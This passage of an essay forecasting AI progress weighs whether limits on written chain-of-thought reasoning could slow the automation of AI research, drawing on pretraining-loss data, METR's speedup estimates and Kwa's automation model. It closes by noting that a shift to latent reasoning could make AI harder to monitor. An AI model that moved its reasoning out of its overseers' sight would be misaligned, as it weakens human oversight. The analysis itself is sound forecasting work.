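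The claim about lost state is also wrong for standard transformers, because the key-value cache keeps the internal results from earlier tokens. Results have to be written down only when they pass from late layers back to early ones.

Lunt admits that the argument is based on intuition from using the models for programming. Its weakest point is that nobody has shown that deep thinking can't be broken into written steps. Lunt suggests that thinking this way would probably take exponentially long, but offers no proof.

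The predictions have a mixed record so far, with a year to go. Lunt expected models to keep reasoning in text, and the leading ones still appear to. Lunt also expected AI to stay on task for much longer, which it does. But Lunt predicted that AI would make no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have already refuted that.

Lunt also expected that AI would not be "meaningfully self-improving". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even so, the increase is large for six months and counts against Lunt's prediction. Lunt's more specific prediction, that AI won't fully automate AI research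 by the end of 2027, is still open.

### Pretraining loss and the speed of research

Pretraining loss provides further evidence on whether progress is levelling off. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures on 22 November, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

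This counts against the assumption in Ge and colleagues' model that basic ability was already levelling off. The change may not last, though. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and the decline should slow again.

In any case, loss is a poor measure of what a model can do with a chain of thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

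Broad indexes of ability didn't show the same sudden acceleration as loss in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model can improve at predicting text without improving as much at reasoning at length. METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

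METR's Anthropic report is more direct evidence about whether progress is slowing, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimates a speedup of 2, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the report as finding neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

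*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same boost from training models to reason, and Anthropic got it later.

If that is right, the November forecasts put too much weight on AI speeding up its own development. But it wouldn't mean chain of thought had reached a limit, since both companies kept improving steadily at the faster rate.

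### If only part of research is out of reach

A limit might affect some research tasks and not others. Kwa's simpler model shows how much this would matter. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI does its share of the work so quickly that only the human share takes time. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, researchers get through their work faster by a factor of

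1 / (1 − f).

With half the tasks automated, the factor is 2. If a limit on reasoning permanently left 10% of tasks to people, the factor could not exceed 10, or 100 if the limit left them 1%. Overall progress would speed up by less than this factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

Kwa's model assumes AI never automates everything, yet in the median case it still reaches 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. A limit that affected only a few tasks would therefore rule out the fastest scenarios but allow very rapid progress. If the limit affected a third of tasks, the speedup could never exceed a factor of 3.

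Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless companies slow down deliberately or progress hits a wall. A wall would require growth in computing power and staff to slow around 2030, nobody to find a better architecture, and companies to find no new way of spending resources that improves performance, so a limit on written reasoning alone wouldn't be enough to cause one.

### Slowing down or changing direction

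Companies that ran into a limit on written reasoning would look for ways around it, and the delay would depend on how long they took to find one. In the example, suppose the horizon stopped growing for a year from January 2027 and then went back to doubling every four months. AI would reach the required horizon in September 2030 instead of September 2029.

Tools are the easiest way around such a limit, and the forecasts already include them. METR's basic test setup lets models run Python programs and gives them simple software that keeps the text within the context window. A limit that applies only to reasoning in text might therefore never show up in the time horizon. For example, tracing connections through a big program in text takes a large number of tokens, but a model can write a search program instead.

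Larger models or models with more layers could do more work per token, but progress from this alone would probably be slow. The time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled about once a year, a third of the speed assumed in the example. If the horizon grew only that fast from January 2027, it would reach the required length in January 2035.

*AI 2027* describes a change to latent reasoning. Lunt agrees that language models would need something like it, but thinks even passing vectors forward would lose information unless the memory were about as large as the model's whole internal state. Lunt also expects such models to be hard to train and expensive to run. *AI 2027* is more optimistic because it assumes thousands of AI agents are already helping with the research when the change happens.

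Lunt and AI 2027 both predict that written reasoning will fall short, and they differ mainly on how quickly researchers can replace it. The delay could be short if AI can do much of the research before the limit becomes serious. But if the limit stops AI from doing that research, people would have to find the new architecture themselves, more slowly.

A limit that forced companies to adopt latent reasoning could give people more time before AI automates research, but it could also make that AI harder to monitor.
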